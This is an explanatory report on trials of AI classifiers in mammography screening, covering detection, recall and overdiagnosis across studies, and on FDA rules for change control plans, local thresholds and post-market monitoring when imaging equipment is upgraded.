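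The evidence that recalls did not increase is weaker. Before adjustment, the AI group's recall rate was 16% higher, and adjusting for the tag widens the gap. The adjusted result must therefore depend mainly on the correction for who read the mammograms, presumably because radiologists who recall many women also used the AI viewer more often. Several checks by Eisemann and colleagues gave similar results, but no adjustment can remove bias from something the team did not measure, such as how difficult an image looked to the radiologist when she chose a viewer.

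About 60% of the extra cancers found in PRAIM (one per 1,000 women) were in situ, and the increase in invasive cancers was small enough to be due to chance. Overdiagnosis is therefore a greater concern in PRAIM than in MASAI, where 30% of the extra cancers were in situ. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers.

### Trials with other arrangements

A trial in Córdoba, Spain, went further than MASAI by testing an AI strategy in which radiologists did not read low-scoring mammograms. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) applied both this strategy and standard double reading to the same 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024, as they report in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*. Under the AI strategy, radiologists read only examinations that scored above 7 on Transpara's ten-point scale, according to the Maimónides Biomedical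 Research Institute of Córdoba's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*.

This excluded about two-thirds of the examinations. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the AI strategy found 15% more cancers but also recalled nearly 15% more women. The recall rate failed the trial's non-inferiority test. Both increases occurred with ordinary digital mammography, but detection and recall stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which combines X-ray images from several angles.

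Applying both strategies to the same women removes any difference between groups, but it makes interval cancers hard to compare. When one strategy finds a cancer, the woman gets treatment, so nobody can know whether the cancer would have appeared before the next screening under the strategy that missed it.

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, also compared reading strategies on the same women. Its radiologists did not see the AI's results during their initial reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (confidence interval 0% to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women.

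In Hungary, a team that included staff of Kheiron, the maker of Mia, added AI as an extra reader after double reading, first at one centre and then at several. Adding AI this way does not reduce the number of human readings, but Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) report in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* that it found additional cancers. The Aberdeen team later reported the same for a similar scheme.

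### Why didn't wrong advice spoil the results?

In the MASAI trial, readers who saw the software's marks found more cancers than pairs of readers working without the software. In Nottingham, however, the marks were associated with readers finding a much smaller share of the cancers the software had not marked. An overall gain in detection can hide such losses, as with the Dutch eye-tracking study.

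Suppose Transpara failed to mark 26 (10%) of the 262 cancers that standard reading would find. The Nottingham figures suggest that readers using the software would overlook 45% of those, or about 12. They could still find 76 more cancers than standard reading by detecting 88 that it would miss.

These errors would also be rare. In Nottingham, the software had missed a cancer in nearly one case in four, whereas in this example it would miss a cancer in about one in 2,000 mammograms. Their rarity limits the total harm but doesn't make each one easier to catch.

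Experience explains less than one might hope. MASAI's radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, but the Nottingham readers were experienced too.

MASAI also kept two readers for high-scoring mammograms. This may explain part of the gain, since the second reader could catch a cancer that the software had marked but the first reader had dismissed. Double reading does not help when the software scores a cancer too low, because the mammogram then goes to a single reader, who sees no mark.

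In PRAIM, radiologists may have missed some cancers because the software had tagged the examinations as normal. In the control group, where neither radiologist submitted a report in the AI viewer, radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations that the software had tagged as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000. In the AI group, they found 20 among 154,891, or 1.3 per 10,000. At the control group's rate, they would have found 36. The difference of 16 is far smaller than the 204 cancers found after an alert.

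Other figures count against that explanation. Radiologists in the AI group sent about as many of the tagged examinations to a consensus conference (5.2%, against 5.1% in the control group) and recalled slightly more of the women, so they evidently didn't pass these examinations without scrutiny. The difference could also be due to chance, since there were only 45 cancers in total and the two groups had different radiologists.

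### What carries over to another programme?

A trial tests a particular version of the software with particular thresholds, machines and readers. One of the two largest studies included far more variety than the other.

| | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 4, in southwest Sweden | 12, in Germany |
| Makers of mammography machines | 1 | 5 |
| AI product | Transpara 1.7.0 | Vara MG, from version 1.0.5 to 2.6.2 |
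| Updates to the AI models | None reported | 3 |
| Comparison before and after an equipment change | None reported | None reported |
| Ethnicity | Not recorded | No results by ethnicity |

MASAI gives the more reliable estimate of the AI's effect, but for a narrower set of conditions. According to ecancer, the limits that the researchers acknowledge include the use of a single country, machine type and AI system. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, makes similar comments and adds that the trial did not assess cost-effectiveness. Hospitals that buy Transpara now may also get a later version than the one tested, which scores some cancers differently.

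PRAIM's variety makes it more likely that its results apply elsewhere. Vara had set its thresholds on earlier German mammograms so that the software would tag about 60% of examinations as normal and issue alerts for 1.5%. The actual figures were 56.7% and 1.5%, so the scores did not shift much overall. But PRAIM's averages could hide low scores on one of the five makes of machine, like those ProFound gave in St. Gallen.

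The average gain in detection is probably the result most likely to carry over to other programmes, since different products achieved it in Sweden, Germany and Spain. The effect on recalls is less predictable and also depends on how many women a programme already recalls. Standard readers in MASAI recalled only 1.9% of women, about half the rate in Wales. The saving in readings applies only where two people now read each mammogram, because it comes from removing second readings.

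A hospital cannot use these results to choose its threshold. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review from September 2026, pooled studies of classifiers working alone and found an average AUC of about 0.89. But it estimates that the AUC in a new setting could range from 0.73 to 0.96, and concludes that a programme needs to validate the software locally. For the London study of AI as a second reader, the developer used 10,000 earlier cases from each centre to choose a threshold, and Warren and colleagues report that the developer would do the same before clinical use. A threshold chosen this way could still become unsuitable if the centre's machines changed afterwards.

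A larger British trial began in November 2026, with recruitment starting in Cambridge. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* describes plans to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites over three years and to test whether one specialist with AI can replace two for most mammograms. The range of sites should make it a better test than MASAI of how AI performs with varied equipment and patients, if the researchers report results by machine and ethnic group. Since the UK screens women every three years, a full count of interval cancers is unlikely before about 2032, and by then the software and many of the machines will probably have changed.

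## What do regulators require of makers and hospitals?

When NHS Grampian's mammography machines got new software, the unchanged classifier flagged about three times as many women. US approval rules mostly deal with changes the maker makes to the classifier, rather than changes to the imaging equipment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers plan in advance for new scanners but does not require it. These rules apply to products sold in the United States; the European Union and the UK have their own.

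### What must a maker show before selling a classifier?

The FDA puts medical devices into three classes, of which class III has the strictest requirements. The Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026), an FDA order on a related type of software, explains that a new type of device starts in class III, whatever its risk, and needs premarket approval unless the FDA moves it to a lower class. The maker of a class II device must meet "special controls", which are testing and labelling requirements for that type of device, and usually also files a 510(k), a submission showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.

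The FDA's clearance letter for MammoScreen 2.0 (2021) places it in class II, as software for detection and diagnosis. *FDA issues final order reclassifying radiological CAD software* (Carey, June 2025) reports that the FDA had moved this type of software from class III to class II. Since MammoScreen was already in class II in 2021, the order seems to have written an existing classification into the federal code and probably changed little for mammography products.

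A related category covers software that helps physicians judge whether a lesion is suspicious of cancer. The regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 21.892.2060 Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, requires the maker to summarise test results in the labelling, with separate analyses for factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment. The maker must also list compatible imaging hardware and describe where the software may perform worse than expected, for example in certain groups of patients.

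A hospital can use this information to check whether the maker tested the classifier on the hospital's model of machine. That might not have helped in Grampian, where all five machines were the same model and only the version of the machines' own software changed. If the labelling names a model but no software version, it covers the machine before and after an upgrade.

The 2026 order arose from a program that measures how much of its blood the heart pumps out with each beat. It requires the maker's test data to be independent of the training data and to include enough cases from important groups, including groups defined by how the images were taken. The maker must be able to report performance and a confidence interval for each group.

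The order sets no minimum number of cases. If a mammography classifier flagged all five cancers imaged on one make of machine, the classifier's maker could report 100% sensitivity, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 48% to 100%. FDA reviewers would have to decide whether five cancers were enough.

The FDA also recommends that test data generally come from several sites that did not supply training data, which would make the test an external validation. The Wisconsin dataset came from a single hospital, so it could not meet this recommendation. But testing at several sites does not guarantee varied equipment, since all four MASAI sites used the same make of machine.

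### How a change control plan works

A maker generally needs a new submission to change its product in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 lets it instead include a predetermined change control plan in its original submission. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the product, the maker can make the planned changes without another review.

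The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan should contain. A 2025 edition from the FDA has replaced it but describes the same three parts. For a mammography classifier, they might look like this:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change, such as accepting images from a new version of the mammography machine's software and using a separate decision threshold for them.
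2. The modification protocol sets out which data the maker will collect, how it will test the change, what result counts as a pass and how it will release the update.
3. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the maker will reduce the risks.

The guidance lists new "makes, models, or versions" of an imaging system among the changes a plan may cover. In one of its examples, software checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. The maker shows, as the plan requires, that the software works equally well on additional X-ray machines, and adds them without a new submission. The rules mainly govern changes to the algorithm, but they also let a maker adapt to changes in imaging equipment.

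The FDA recommends that a plan cover a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, so a promise to support every future mammography machine would probably be too vague. But in one example in the guidance, a maker extends skin-lesion software to any smartphone or tablet whose camera meets a minimum specification, provided the software also reaches a set level of performance. A mammography plan could do the same for machines with a minimum resolution. The performance test would be essential, because machines that meet the same specification can process images differently.

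### How much evidence would a planned change need?

The maker proposes the pass mark, and the FDA reviews it. In one of the guidance's examples, the maker must show that sensitivity has not fallen by more than a preset margin. MASAI used the same kind of test, called a non-inferiority test, for interval cancers.

Suppose a classifier has a true sensitivity of 90% on images from both the old and the new version of a mammography machine's software. The maker wants an 80% chance of showing that sensitivity on the new version is no more than five percentage points lower, using the usual one-sided 2.5% significance level. The number of cancers it needs from each version is approximately:

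number of cancers = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 565

At six cancers per 1,000 women, about 94,000 women would have to attend screening on machines with the new version. With a margin of ten percentage points, the maker would need only about 140 cancers from each version. But a classifier that misses nearly 20% of cancers instead of 10% could pass with the wider margin.

A maker can reach these numbers more easily by collecting cancer cases from many hospitals. The change control plan removes the wait for a second FDA review, but the maker still has to wait until enough hospitals have installed the new version and found enough cancers with it. In the meantime, some hospitals may be using the classifier on images from upgraded machines.

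The choice of follow-up could also put a change outside the plan. In an FDA example about ventilator software, the maker retrained its model as planned but had to use a different reference standard (the method for establishing the correct answers). The FDA treats this as a departure from the plan that requires a new submission.

A maker of mammography classifiers could easily run into the same problem. If its protocol requires three years of follow-up and it stops at one year to get results sooner, it departs from the protocol and also changes what it is measuring, because sensitivity depends heavily on the length of follow-up. A maker that wants to respond quickly to upgrades should therefore plan a shorter follow-up from the start and use it for both versions.

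### Different thresholds for different hospitals

A plan can also allow the same product to work differently at different sites. The FDA calls these changes local adaptations and wants the maker to state which local conditions would justify them. The two thresholds in Grampian, one for each version of the machines' software, would fit this description well.

The maker must also say whether people or the software will make the changes. The method that Kheiron staff helped to develop for aligning scores between machines could run automatically. The FDA is willing to consider automatic changes, but notes that they are more complex and suggests that makers limit how much the software can change by itself. For example, the software could correct small shifts in the scores and leave larger ones for a person to investigate.

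The table below applies the guidance to a hospital that upgrades its mammography machines, as Grampian did. The first row is an inference from the FDA's general test of whether a manufacturer has modified its device.

| What the classifier's maker does after the upgrade | Does it need a new FDA submission? |
|---|---|
| Leaves the classifier unchanged | No, because it has not modified its product |
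| Adds a threshold that its authorised plan covers, and follows the protocol | No, but it must document the change |
| Adds a threshold that no plan covers | Yes, if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
| Adds a threshold that its plan covers, but departs from the protocol | Probably |

A new threshold could easily count as a significant change. In Grampian, the local thresholds removed most of the flags but also made the classifier miss more cancers. If the cleared product already let hospitals choose among several thresholds, switching between them might not count as a modification.

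The first row is the most troubling. A maker that does nothing after an upgrade avoids the question of whether it needs a new submission, even though the classifier may then flag too many women or miss cancers. Makers must still have procedures for correcting problems with their products, according to the guidance, so a maker that learned of a sudden jump in flags could not ignore it. But someone first has to notice the jump and report it.

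A maker doesn't have to carry out the changes in its authorised plan, and the FDA doesn't count leaving one out as a departure from the plan. A hospital therefore can't assume that a plan for new scanner software means the maker has tested the version the hospital is about to install. The hospital has to check the current labelling or ask the maker.

### Measuring performance after a product is on sale

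Tests before a product goes on sale can't cover every later change in equipment. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA notes that makers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks. These methods give a baseline, but the agency writes that they are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It lists changes in clinical practice, patients, data inputs and healthcare infrastructure as possible causes of worse performance.

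The FDA asked makers and hospitals what should trigger a closer evaluation, how to combine automated monitoring with expert review, and where to get data of sufficient quality. A screening service faces largely the same questions when its scores start to drift. The FDA also asked how users' behaviour affects performance over time, which matters if radiologists search less carefully once they trust the software. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The FDA stressed that the request was for discussion only and neither set nor proposed policy, so it does not oblige hospitals to chart their scores or makers to watch for drift.

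In October 2025, the AI company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to partially exempt several types of radiology software from 510(k) review, which takes place before a device is sold. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), these included software for lesions suspicious of cancer and software for detection and diagnosis, the type MammoScreen belongs to.

On 1 April 2026, the FDA denied a petition to exempt radiology AI devices from 510(k) review. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring products after sale. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* adds that the FDA did not accept an earlier clearance as proof that a company was competent to develop other devices. The agency suggested that makers use change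 control plans to achieve some of what the petition sought.

According to the two documents, the FDA kept the review before sale partly because monitoring afterwards has limits, but it had already acknowledged that the usual tests before sale do not predict performance in changing conditions. Change control plans help only if the maker foresaw the change, and they can't replace the review of a new function. In the feeding-tube example, the maker wants to use the same X-rays to detect a collapsed lung, and the FDA requires a new submission even though the new function is as accurate as the original one.

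### Who has to act when a hospital upgrades its machine?

The classifier's maker has the clearest duties under these rules. It must state which equipment its product is compatible with, test any changes it makes, and either follow its plan or consider a new submission. Usually only the maker can retrain the classifier, but it may not know when a hospital upgrades unless the hospital tells it or the software reads the version number stored with each image.

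The maker of a mammography machine has to assess whether an upgrade could significantly affect the machine's safety or effectiveness, which is the FDA's general test for changes to a device. An upgrade could pass a test with human readers and still disrupt a classifier, as Grampian's experience suggests. The machine's maker could help by giving classifier makers sample images from a new version before hospitals install it.

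The hospital decides when to install the upgrade, so it is in the best position to warn everyone else involved. The FDA's change control guidance is addressed to makers and FDA staff. Hospitals' duties come from other sources, including federal quality standards for mammography facilities and their equipment. Before an upgrade, a hospital would do well to ask the classifier's maker in writing whether it has tested the classifier with the upgrade, and on how many cancers. If the maker hasn't, the hospital can run the classifier on the upgraded machine without showing physicians its scores until the hospital has checked them.

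Radiologists need to know when the meaning of a score has changed. The 2026 Federal Register order on heart-measuring software lists users' misunderstanding of an update as a separate health risk, because it could lead to misuse and a wrong diagnosis. The maker must therefore include a version history in the labelling and explain how it will inform users of changes. This would help a radiologist after a recalibration, when a score that didn't call for a recall before might now do so. But the classifier's version history will have no new entry if only the mammography machine has changed.

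FDA clearance determines whether a company may sell a classifier. American courts decide separately, mainly under state malpractice law, whether a radiologist is liable for missing a cancer after following or overriding its score.
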